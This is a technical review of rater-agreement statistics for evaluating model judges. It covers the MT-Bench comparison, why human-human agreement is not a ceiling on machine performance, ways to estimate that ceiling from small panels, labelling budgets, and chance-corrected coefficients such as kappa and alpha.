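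Such a rise can occur even if the model isn't especially good at predicting group opinion. Nakamura and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.07 when they compared the models' majority vote with individual humans. Combining several labels removes some of the quirks of individual raters, whether human or model. Researchers have to look at contested items separately to learn how a judge behaves on them.

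### How firm is the four-point lead?

The comparison between 85% and 81% has another weakness. Leaving out ties removes the pairs on which a judge or rater saw no difference. It also removes every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, because the researchers had recorded those as ties. GPT-4's score without ties therefore covers only the pairs on which it was consistent. The humans voted on each pair in one order only, so nobody checked their votes for the same inconsistency.

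A judge's agreement without ties means little unless the reader also knows how many comparisons it covers. Claude-v1 was one of the weaker judges in Zheng and colleagues' study, and gave the same verdict less than a quarter of the time when they swapped the order of two very similar answers. With ties included, it agreed with the human experts on 54% of first-turn comparisons, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Without ties, both reached 85%, but Claude-v1's score covered 648 of its original 1,341 comparisons, while GPT-4's covered 859 of 1,343. When GPT-4 scored answers one at a time, its agreement was 60% with ties, below the human-human figure of 63%, and also rose to 85% without them.

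The figures for GPT-4 and the humans also rest on different items. GPT-4's 85% comes from 859 comparisons with human votes, including items that only one person rated. The humans' 81% comes from 479 comparisons, all on items with at least two raters. The mix of items matters because GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. If the items with at least two raters included more pairs of closely matched models, the humans had a harder task. A fairer comparison would score GPT-4 only on the items used to calculate the humans' 81%.

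The interface may also have favored GPT-4. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. People said it was in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Any changed votes included in the agreement figures would have raised GPT-4's score, and human raters had no similar chance to change one another's votes.

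Even without these problems, the lead is small for the amount of data. If every comparison were independent, the standard error of the four-point gap would be about two points:

√(0.85 × 0.15/859 + 0.81 × 0.19/479) ≈ 0.022

The four-point gap is a little under two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This calculation is rough because one person's votes appear in many comparisons, which makes each percentage less precise. The two percentages also share some votes, which could make the gap between them more precise. On the second turn, the gap was three points, with almost the same number of comparisons. Haldar and Hockenmaier, and separately Calderon and colleagues, later reanalysed these votes using other measures and reached less favourable conclusions about model judges.

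## Is human agreement an upper limit on machine performance?

Researchers compared machines with human raters long before anyone used a language model as a judge, and many of them took human-human agreement to be the highest score a machine could get. The belief rests on a short argument:

1. When careful raters give an item different labels, the right label is uncertain.
2. No machine can predict an uncertain label better than a person can, so no machine can match a rater more often than another rater does.
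3. Human-human agreement is therefore the most that any machine can score.

A machine judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This difference doesn't have to be luck or a flaw in the comparison. Human raters are uncertain about much of what judges grade, and when two of them are compared, the uncertainty of both lowers their agreement. A machine doesn't have to share that uncertainty.

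### Where the belief came from

An early version of this idea appears in Gale, Church and Yarowsky's *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (1992). Their programs decided which meaning of a word a text was using, such as whether a "crane" was a bird or a machine. To work out what counted as a good score, they set a lower bound using a program that ignored the context and always chose the word's most common sense. It was right 75% of the time on ambiguous words. For the upper bound, they assumed that disagreement among human judges was the main limit on their ability to measure performance.

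Gale and colleagues had two very different estimates of human agreement. In an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences containing common nouns by sense and reached only 68% of the possible agreements, which put the upper bound below the lower bound. Gale and colleagues concluded that such a task was too hard to be useful for testing programs and designed an easier one. Five judges looked at 82 pairs of text extracts and decided whether a word had the same sense in both. Their agreement was 96.8%.

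The 96.8% is the average rate at which a judge sided with the majority. This majority share is the true ceiling for those votes. Pairwise agreement, calculated from the results for each judge, was about 94%. Gale and colleagues used the right quantity for an upper bound here, though they did not distinguish it from pairwise agreement.

Resnik and Lin (2010), in the handbook chapter *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, quote the 1992 paper and call human agreement the "upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Their example is WordNet, a dictionary database that makes very fine distinctions between senses, such as chilling something and growing chilly. They ask whether any program could match human choices 95% of the time if people choose the same WordNet sense only 75% of the time. Within a few lines, they move from a limit on measurement to a limit on performance itself, concluding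 that human agreement is generally viewed as "the upper bound on automatic performance".

A judge's average agreement with two raters can be at most halfway between the raters' own agreement and 100%. If the raters agree 75% of the time, the limit is 87.5%, so a judge could reach 80% or 85% but not 95%.

In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen tried to find out who had established that human agreement is an upper limit on machine performance. Their paper, *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, lists six explicit statements of this belief, including those by Gale and colleagues and by Resnik and Lin. They searched the literature themselves and hired a professional search service, but neither search found a source that proved it.

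The belief persisted after their paper. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list 15 papers from 2017 onwards that repeat it, including one with Richie as lead author. In lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Titov tells students they can think of the agreement rate as an upper bound, or "human ceiling", on a system's accuracy.

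### Why a machine can beat the human figure

Imagine everyone who might have rated an item, and let pₖ be the share of them who would choose label k. A judge that gives label k matches a randomly chosen rater with probability pₖ. A second rater gives label k with probability pₖ and then matches the first with the same probability, so the chance that two raters agree is:

human-human agreement on the item = Σ pₖ²

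The expected agreement between two human raters is an average of the scores a judge could get by giving each label, weighted by how often people choose that label. A judge that always gives the most common label gets the largest of those scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so this judge never does worse than a human rater.

Suppose 75% of people would choose A and 25% would choose B. Someone who chooses A agrees with 75% of the others, and someone who chooses B agrees with 25%. Average agreement between people is therefore 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A judge that always chooses A agrees with 75% of people, because it always chooses the majority answer.

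| Split of opinion | Two raters agree | Judge that gives the commonest label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| 75/25 | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With two labels, if p is the share of raters who choose the more common one, the best judge's agreement with a rater exceeds the agreement between two raters by (1 − p)(2p − 1). This difference is largest when raters split 75/25. With more labels it can be larger. If half of all raters choose one label and the rest are spread across dozens of others, two raters agree only slightly more than 25% of the time, while the best judge agrees with a rater 50% of the time.

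The judge only needs to predict what most people would say about the item. It doesn't need to remove the uncertainty, since it still disagrees with a quarter of the raters when they split 75/25.

A judge that chose each label as often as people do would agree with people exactly as often as they agree with each other. That rate is therefore a typical rater's score, and a judge that exceeds it predicts people's labels better than a typical person does.

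This parity holds for a judge that resembles a rater drawn from the same large pool. When a study has only a few raters with different habits, a judge can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, just by falling between them. Suppose that on borderline replies a strict rater says "toxic" 90% of the time and a lenient one says it 50% of the time, each deciding independently. They agree on 50% of replies. A judge that says "toxic" at random 70% of the time, and so is as inconsistent as a person with that rate would be, agrees with the strict rater on 66% of replies and the lenient one on 50%, an average of 58%.

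### How high the ceiling can be

For a large pool of raters, human-human agreement limits the range in which the ceiling can fall but doesn't determine its exact value. Suppose there are two labels, and let d be the share of raters who choose the more common label on an item minus the share who choose the other, so that d is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Two random raters agree on the item with probability (1 + d²)/2, and the best possible judge agrees with a random rater with probability (1 + d)/2.

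Both formulas can be averaged over items. Because d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so the ceiling can't be lower than human-human agreement. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d². If H is human-human agreement, this gives:

H ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2H − 1)) / 2

When two human raters agree on 81% of items (H = 81%), the ceiling on a judge's agreement with a human rater is between 81% and 89.4%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. The ceiling is 81% if people are unanimous on 62% of items and evenly split on the other 38%. The best judge then agrees with a human rater every time on the first group and half the time on the second, as another human would. The ceiling is 89.4% if every item is equally contested, with about 89% of people on one side and 11% on the other. Most real datasets probably fall between these extremes.

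The old belief that human agreement is an upper limit on machine performance holds only when every item is either unanimous or evenly split. Even a slight majority on some of the contested items raises the ceiling above human-human agreement.

The range of possible ceilings narrows as human agreement (H) rises. With two labels, it runs from 60% to 72% when H is 60%, and from 95% to 97% when H is 95%. With more than two labels, the lower end is still H, and the upper end can't exceed √H, which is 90% when H is 81%.

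These limits describe people in general, but the MT-Bench ceiling of 90% comes from only a few votes per item, so it can be slightly higher than the 89.4% allowed here.

### Agreement and being right

The case for a human limit is weaker still if "performance" means giving correct answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that when nobody can observe the correct labels, the raters' average accuracy can't exceed roughly the square root of their pairwise agreement. If two raters are each right with probability a, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right, and therefore agree, at least a² of the time. So agreement of 81% means that the average rater is right at most 90% of the time.

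This proof allows the machine to be right every time, in which case it would agree with each rater exactly as often as that rater was right.

Xu and colleagues also give a way to show that a machine is more accurate than the average rater. They treat the machine's agreement with the combined human label as a minimum for its accuracy, then check whether that minimum exceeds the maximum for the average rater's accuracy. By this test, some models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another were probably already more accurate than the average rater.

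The test assumes that when the combined human label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. With two labels, this means the machine must be right at least half the time on the items that most people get wrong. This may not hold for model judges, because a model that has learned from human labels may have learned the same mistakes.

Older evidence suggests that a model can surpass the people it learned from. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Goldberg, who found that simple statistical models trained to imitate experts' predictions were more accurate than the experts. One likely reason is that such a model learns how the experts usually weigh the evidence but doesn't reproduce their lapses.

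The original claim by Gale and colleagues, that disagreement limits measurement, is partly true. Suppose two-label raters are each right 80% of the time, independently, which gives human-human agreement of 68%. If a program's errors are also independent of theirs, its score against them will be:

- 68% if it is right 80% of the time
- 74% if it is right 90% of the time
- 80% if it is always right

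Unreliable raters thus shrink a ten-point difference in accuracy to six points, so a study needs several times as many items to detect it. But the better program still gets the higher score, and scores can exceed 68%.

### Machines that passed human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen looked for real systems that had scored higher than human agreement. Their search service found about 100 papers, and they excluded those in which human agreement was higher than the machine's score and those that didn't discuss the comparison. This left six papers with 20 such systems, whose median lead over human agreement was about 0.08. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in court testimony, and spotting misplaced stress in German spoken by French people.

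Comparing machine scores with human agreement is often unfair to the humans. Most of the papers gave the machine's score as F1, which combines the share of its findings that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Boguslav and Cohen compared these F1 scores with chance-corrected coefficients of human agreement, such as kappa. If two labels are equally common and two people agree 80% of the time, their kappa is 0.6, but F1 between them is about 0.8. A program no better than a third rater would therefore appear to beat them by 0.2.

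Boguslav and Cohen defend comparing a machine's F1 score with human raters' kappa for tasks in which people mark phrases in a text. Almost every possible phrase goes unmarked, so raters rarely mark the same phrase by chance, and kappa and F1 are nearly equal. This reasoning holds for marking medical terms in clinical notes but not for choosing between "lying" and "truthful". In the lie-detection study, the raters' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, which an F1 score can very easily exceed.

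One of the six papers has a stronger comparison. It reports on a contest to extract timelines from clinical notes. An adjudicator settled the final labels. Some systems scored higher than the agreement between annotators, and a few also scored higher than the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator.

Boguslav and Cohen chose the 20 systems because they had beaten human agreement, so the sample can't show how often machines do so. One fair counterexample is still enough to refute a universal rule, but the selection matters for their argument that the results are more than noise. They support that argument with correlations between human agreement and machine scores, which were 0.81 among the 20 systems, 0.65 among systems that had not beaten human agreement, and 0.51 in both groups combined.

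Sorting the systems into winners and losers would alone produce some correlation. If we draw pairs of unrelated numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep only those in which the second is larger, the correlation is about 0.5. This may be why both groups have a higher correlation than the combined data. And if each machine's true score equalled human agreement, random error would still put about half of them above it, and the two figures would be strongly correlated, so the correlations can't rule out noise.

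*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) offers a fairer comparison, since it scores humans and machines on the same measures. Mozetič and colleagues had 83 native speakers label 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, then trained classifiers on the labels. Their main hypothesis was that human agreement sets an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

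The classifier's Krippendorff's alpha was lower than the humans' in English (0.516 against 0.613) and slightly lower in Polish (0.536 against 0.571). It was slightly higher in Bulgarian (0.378 against 0.367), and higher in German even with little training data. The classifier also had a higher F1 than the humans in Polish and Slovenian.

Mozetič and colleagues did not treat these results as evidence against their hypothesis. They argue that when alpha is below 0.4, as in Bulgarian and German, human agreement is too low to be a good guide to the task's difficulty. That may be sensible advice about data quality, but it excludes cases in which the proposed limit failed. The lead in Bulgarian was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the exception doesn't cover the F1 results in Polish and Slovenian.

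They also noticed that the Polish classifier stopped improving close to the human figure, after about 150,000 tweets, and concluded that further labelling wasn't worthwhile. But the plateau may have come from the kind of classifier they used rather than from human disagreement, and a different kind of model might have performed better.

### Simulated raters

Richie and colleagues used simulations, which let them control how the raters behaved and score raters and models on the same measure. In the simplest version, each item is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated raters each label it positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so they are usually consistent on extreme items and close to guessing when x is near zero. Each labels half of 1,000 training items, and both label the same 100 test items. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, learns from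 the training labels and then labels the test items.

Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters scored 0.58 against each other. On kappa, the model scored about 0.35 and the raters 0.16.

The probability model above predicts these results. With this distribution of x, two raters should agree 58.7% of the time, and a judge that always gives the more likely label should match a rater 67.5% of the time. F1 should be the same, because the two labels are equally common. The trained model was therefore almost at the ceiling, even though it was trained on inconsistent labels, with only one per item. Over 1,000 items, the raters' random choices largely cancelled out.

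The two simulated raters follow the same rule, so the results could equally describe one person labelling the test items twice. This means a machine can also agree with a person more often than that person agrees with their own earlier labels.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less idealized. They gave the raters different thresholds, varied how consistent they were, and let them use a second piece of information that the model didn't have. They also tried a model whose labels were partly random. The model's average F1 was higher than the raters' in 46 of the 54 combinations.

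In all eight combinations where the humans did better, the model lacked the second piece of information, and in seven it also chose its labels partly at random. The model's lead was larger when the raters had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise between them. In the combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, the raters' kappa was 0.61 and their thresholds differed slightly, and the model did better than the humans even though it lacked a little of their information.

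The simulations show that a machine can exceed human agreement under simple conditions, but real judges may miss far more than one minor variable. A judge that can't check a calculation or doesn't know the subject may perform well below the raters, however high the ceiling is.

### Human agreement as a forecast

Human-human agreement doesn't cap a machine's score, but it helps predict that score. The lowest and highest possible values of the ceiling both rise with agreement, so even a perfect judge will score poorly when raters rarely agree. In the simplest simulation by Richie and colleagues, the raters' agreement correlated with the model's score at 0.48 across runs. The task was the same in every run, so the correlation reflects chance variation in the test labels. When the raters happened to give the likelier label more often, they agreed more with both the model and each other.

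Evidence from different tasks is more useful for a forecast. Across the 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, agreement between models and humans rose and fell with agreement among the human coders. All the models except an older, weaker one roughly matched the coders' level of agreement with each other, which this report calls parity with a typical coder. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the coders much less than the models did.

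Richie and colleagues suggest that this connection helped the belief persist. For decades, most language-processing programs missed much of what people could see in a text, so they scored below human agreement. They also scored lower on tasks where humans agreed less, which made it look as if human disagreement was limiting their scores. Among the systems Boguslav and Cohen examined that did not exceed human agreement, the median shortfall was 0.17. The belief also made programs look better, because one that came close to the supposed limit seemed to have almost solved its task.

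Treating human agreement as an upper limit may also have led researchers to abandon useful data. Richie and colleagues cite the case of SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. It was published in 2015 partly because programs had reached the "inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on older sets. Those older sets might still have distinguished good programs from better ones, since the correlations used to score such programs can also exceed the correlation between two human raters.

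## Estimating the ceiling from a small panel

The votes determine the highest score a judge could reach against the raters who cast them. Researchers usually want the ceiling for the whole pool those raters came from, such as all the crowd workers they might have hired. On each item, that ceiling is the share of the pool who would choose the most common label, and a few votes give only a rough estimate of it.

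### Why the panel's own majority scores too high

The obvious estimate of the ceiling, the panel's average majority share, is too high on average because it scores the majority label against the same raters who produced it.

Suppose 80% of the pool would label an item A and 20% would label it B. No judge can agree with a randomly chosen person more than 80% of the time. Three raters will be unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³) and split 2–1 the other 48%, so the expected estimate is:

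0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.84

The extra four points come from the 10% of panels in which B wins by chance. In those panels, the majority label matches two or three of the raters, while a judge's label of A would match at most one. With five raters, B wins less often, and the estimate falls to about 81%.

The error is much larger when opinion is evenly divided. If every rater is effectively tossing a coin, the true ceiling is 50%, but the estimate from three raters averages 75%, because at least two of them always agree.

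Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, used a similar model to estimate how many unanimous items raters agreed on by chance. They assumed that raters always agree on easy items and guess on hard ones. If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items and both labels are equally common, the 100 disagreements suggest that the raters agreed by chance on about 100 other hard items. At 95% confidence, up to 13.8% of the agreed items could be hard. A third rater would lower that limit to 7.7%.

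### Leaving one rater out

Researchers can avoid this circularity by scoring each rater against the majority label of the other raters, so that the rater being scored has no influence on the label. They break ties at random and average the results.

This leave-one-out estimate tends to be too low. On the 80% item, a rater matches the others' label 80% of the time if that label is A, but only 20% of the time if it is B. The others' label is sometimes B, so the average falls below 80%.

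With three raters, leave-one-out gives the same result as human-human agreement. The two remaining raters either agree or split, and breaking a split at random is equivalent to picking one of them at random, so the held-out rater is in effect compared with one other person. On the 80% item, both figures are 68%. With four raters, the other three have a majority for A 89.6% of the time, and the estimate rises to about 74% (0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2).

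| Raters | 80% item: panel majority | 80% item: leave-one-out | Coin toss: panel majority | Coin toss: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 84% | 68% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 or 5 | 81% | 74% | 69% | 50% |
| 6 or 7 | 81% | 77% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 or 11 | 80% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| True ceiling | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

On average, the true ceiling lies between the two estimates, and both approach it as the panel grows. In a single small study, both can still fall on the same side of it by chance. With two labels, adding a third rater to a panel of two, or a fifth to a panel of four, makes both estimates less variable but doesn't change their averages.

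Averaging the two estimates does not fix the problem. With three raters, the average is too low for the 80% item (76%) and too high for the coin toss (62.5%).

### What three votes can't show

Two sets of items can split panels of three equally often and still have different ceilings. Suppose raters all agree on 52% of the items in the first set and divide 50/50 on the other 48%, while in the second set they all agree on 25% and divide 80/20 on the other 75%. Panels of three will split on 36% of the items in either set, so human-human agreement is 76% and the panel majority matches 88% of the panel's own votes. But the true ceiling is 76% for the first set and 85% for the second.

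Five raters per item would reveal the difference. In the first set, 30% of items would have 3–2 votes and 15% would have 4–1 votes. In the second, 19% would have 3–2 votes and 31% would have 4–1 votes.

The same uncertainty affects the MT-Bench study, whose ceiling of 90% came from the experts' votes. With so few ratings per item, a leave-one-out estimate is close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 81%. The ceiling for experts in general was therefore probably between 81% and 90%. GPT-4's agreement was 85%, so it may have had five points left to gain or may already have reached the ceiling.

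### AlpacaEval's human agreement

AlpacaEval, a tool that ranks chatbots by having a model judge compare their answers, includes a leave-one-out estimate of human agreement. For each of 648 instructions, four crowd workers compared two answers. The developers scored each of the 2,592 labels against the most common label among the other three for that instruction, breaking ties at random. The average agreement was 65.7%.

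They scored model judges in the same way, and a judge based on GPT-4 reached 69.2%. This doesn't mean that it beat the ceiling. The 65.7% is the rate at which one worker agreed with the majority of three others, so it also measures how well that majority predicts one worker. That makes it a low estimate of the ceiling on agreement with individuals. The judge's 69.2% measures only how well it predicts a majority, which is easier to predict than an individual. On the 80% item, a judge that always said A would match the majority of three raters 90% of the time but a single rater only 80%.

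The leave-one-out figure also limits the high estimate. If every worker chose one of the two answers, votes of 4–0 and 3–1 score the same under both methods. A 2–2 vote scores zero under leave-one-out, because the other three workers always favor the opposite answer 2–1, but it scores 1/2 when the panel's majority answer is compared with all four votes. The high estimate is therefore 65.7% plus half the share of 2–2 votes. A leave-one-out figure of 65.7% requires that share to be between 12% and 34%, so the high estimate is between 72% and 83%.

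A rule that always chose the longer answer scored 62.2%, only 3.5 points below the workers. The developers suspect that the workers are biased toward longer answers. Any ceiling computed from these votes applies to agreement with people who tend to like long answers.

### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the same pair of estimates when they test models of the brain. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) measure how differently each person's brain responds to every pair of stimuli, such as two photographs. A model predicts these differences, and its score is the average correlation between its predictions and each person's measurements. Brain measurements are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Nili and colleagues call the true model's expected score the *noise ceiling*.

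The upper estimate comes from correlating each person's measurements with the average of everyone's, including their own. It is too high because the average is "overfitted" to the people in it. The lower estimate comes from correlating each person's measurements with the average of everyone else's, and it is too low because the amount of data is limited. The range between the two is charted as a grey band. In a simulation with 12 people, the true model's score fell inside the band.

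They also advise researchers to look for a better model if the best one falls short of the band, and to get better measurements if it reaches the band but the band is far below 1. For a judge, better measurements could mean more raters, more careful raters or clearer instructions. If a judge's agreement with individual raters falls inside the band, the existing votes aren't enough to determine whether the judge has room to improve.

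Both ends of the band also have a margin of error, because the people and the stimuli are samples. A common way to estimate such a margin is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that drawing people and stimuli at the same time counts the measurement noise three times and makes the margin too wide. Their correction combines the variance from three bootstraps, one that redraws only people, one that redraws only stimuli, and one that redraws both:

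corrected variance = 2 × (people only + stimuli only) − both

The triple counting occurs in any experiment whose results depend jointly on two such factors, so it also applies when the same raters label every item. Bootstrapping raters can also inflate agreement, because the same rater can be drawn twice and will agree with themselves perfectly. With three raters, this happens in a third of the pairs and would raise human-human agreement from 68% to about 79%. Schütt and colleagues leave out comparisons between a stimulus and itself, and leaving out pairs that match a rater with themselves solves the problem here.

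### Correcting for missing votes

Small panels are even less informative when there are many labels, because three votes can show at most three of the labels that people would pick. Inoshita studied this problem in GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by an average of 3.4 people each. Inoshita expresses the limit as the error no classifier can avoid, which is 100% minus the ceiling.

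The simplest method treats the vote shares on each item as the shares in the whole pool. This is equivalent to using the panel majority, so it underestimates the unavoidable error. Inoshita instead uses an estimator designed for very small samples, which allows for labels that nobody on the panel chose. A third method estimates from all the items which patterns of opinion are common, such as near-unanimity or confusion between two particular emotions, and uses these patterns to improve the estimate for each item when it has only a few votes.

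When Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes, the unavoidable error was 25.8% by the simplest method and 39.1% by the small-sample estimator. The accuracy ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 74%. A standard emotion classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which looks 13 points short of the limit by the simplest method but about equal to it by the small-sample estimator.

Inoshita estimated how much of the classifier's error was unavoidable by dividing each item's raters into two groups, estimating the limit from one and scoring the classifier against the other. This prevents the same raters' quirks from affecting both numbers. Estimates of the unavoidable share ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had less error than the limit allows, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the limit is wrong or that test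 labels have leaked into training.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness rather than real differences of opinion. Inoshita estimated how often raters gave a label unrelated to the text and removed that effect from the simplest estimate, giving an even smaller, deliberately cautious figure for the unavoidable error. A judge scored against the actual raters loses points when they are careless, so it may not be able to reach the corrected ceiling in practice.

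Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable, the figure supported by the most cautious combination of methods. This is evidence against the assumption that all remaining error comes from the model, but it is little help in estimating how close a classifier is to the ceiling. The results are also of limited relevance to current judges, because the only large language model in the study was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

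The gap between the low and high estimates was smaller for the dataset with more raters. It was about ten points for GoEmotions with four classes and about five points for BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with an average of 8.5 raters per item. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the extra raters may not fully explain the smaller gap.

### More items or more raters?

A team that can afford 1,000 labels could get one label on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

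One label per item is usually best for finding out which of two systems is better. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for two classifiers that choose between two labels, provided the budget is large enough and raters are right more often than wrong. Taking the majority of three labels makes the answer key more accurate, but it multiplies the better classifier's expected lead by at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items divides random error by √3, or about 1.73. The result can fail if the raters' mistakes favour the worse classifier, for example because it makes the same mistakes.

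Experiments with real labels also support labeling more items rather than collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and spreading the labels over more items did better in all of them, significantly so in 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped predict the panel's votes, but each helped less than the one before. On one dataset, the first extra label reduced the prediction error (log loss) by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

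The advice changes when researchers care about the spread of opinion on each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that answers as people do and a slightly worse one, then looked for the fewest labels needed to tell them apart reliably. For comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, comparing majority labels took 2,500 labels, one per comment. Comparing the full spread of answers took 1,000 labels, with 120 on each of about eight comments. The majority-label comparison worked best with one or two raters per item on four of the five sets of labels. The fifth set, which had 12 possible labels, needed 100 raters per item.

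*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises this work as showing that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten may be needed. This applies mainly to measuring the range of opinion, since the paper also recommends more items for comparisons with the majority label. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice between more raters and more items also depended on the metric when ratings were numerical. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in the models' average error required at least 25 raters per item. When the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human average, extra items helped more than extra raters.

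Estimating the ceiling requires several raters per item, because it depends on how opinion divides on each one. With only one label per item, the panel majority always matches that label, so its score of 100% is meaningless. Adding items reduces random error but not the bias from small panels. If every item divided opinion 80/20, 1,000 labels spread over panels of three would put the high estimate at 84%, give or take about one point, when the true ceiling is 80%. Panels of ten would put it at 80%, with a slightly larger margin. Real items vary in how they divide opinion, so the margin for 100 items would be wider in practice.

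These calculations treat every label as independent, but one person usually labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters using toxicity labels that people had produced in batches of 20 comments. When their simulation ignored who had labelled what, 500 labels were enough to tell two models apart by how well they matched the majority. When it kept each batch and its raters together, the same comparison required 2,500 labels. If the same ten people label every item, their labels may therefore be weaker evidence about the wider pool of raters than the number of labels suggests.

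To both compare judges and estimate the ceiling, a team that can collect 2,000 labels could get one for each of 1,000 items and ten for each of another 100. It should choose the 100 at random, because unusually hard items would make the estimated ceiling too low for the rest. It should also record which rater gave each label, to check whether a few people account for most of the disagreement.

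## Chance-corrected coefficients and correlations

Two people who label most items A will often agree even if neither has read them. A raw percentage counts those matches in full, so many papers report a chance-corrected coefficient, such as kappa or alpha, which compares agreement with the level that label frequencies alone would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

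A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For a panel, observed agreement is the usual pairwise figure. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

### What counts as chance

In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 lines of dialogue into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70 lines. One labels 30 lines as statements and the other labels 40.

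*Cohen's kappa* compares two raters and estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label proportions. If both labelled at random in those proportions, they would both choose "statement" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and "request" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is 0.348.

*Fleiss' kappa* pools everyone's labels before estimating chance. Statements make up 35% of the pooled labels, so chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% and the coefficient is 0.341. It works for panels of any size. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, an older two-rater coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa, so "kappa" in a paper with three or more raters can mean different things.

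*Krippendorff's alpha* also pools the labels, but it adjusts for small samples, which raises the figure here to 0.344. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others, such as a 1 and a 5 compared with a 4 and a 5. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between labels, and different choices give different alphas for the same ratings. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label everything, but the two differ slightly in this example.

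The *average of pairwise Cohen's kappas* uses a separate estimate of chance agreement for each pair of raters. The individual kappas can show which rater disagrees with the others, although Artstein and Poesio prefer coefficients designed for whole panels.

Fleiss' kappa and alpha treat raters as interchangeable, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether other people following the same instructions would produce the same labels. Cohen's kappa describes two particular raters. Suppose a strict rater marks 70 of 100 replies as toxic, and a lenient one marks only 30 of those 70. They agree on 60 replies. Cohen's kappa is 0.31 but Fleiss' kappa is 0.20, because Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own labeling rate, and raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance. Cohen's kappa therefore only partly penalizes a difference in strictness, even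 when the lenient rater is a judge. The gap between the two coefficients is usually much smaller than this, and it shrinks as panels grow.

### Two sets of items with 80% agreement

In the earlier example of 100 items, with 70 unanimous and 30 split 2–1, human-human agreement is 80% and the ceiling is 90%, regardless of which label most raters chose for each item. The chance-corrected figure, however, depends heavily on those labels.

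| | Balanced labels | A wins every item |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous items | 35 for A, 35 for B | 70 for A |
| Split items | 15 for A, 15 for B | 30 for A |
| Votes for A | 50% | 90% |
| Human-human agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Ceiling | 90% | 90% |
| Judge that always says A | 50% | 90% |

When A wins every item, kappa is negative because no two raters choose B for the same item. If each rater had chosen B at random 10% of the time, about three of the 100 items would have received at least two B votes. The votes provide no evidence that the raters can tell B items from A items.

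A judge that always outputs A reaches the 90% ceiling in this case and exceeds human-human agreement by ten points. A raw percentage should therefore appear with either the label frequencies or the score of a judge that always gives the most common label. Cohen's kappa is 0 for such a judge because its observed agreement with any rater equals the agreement expected by chance.

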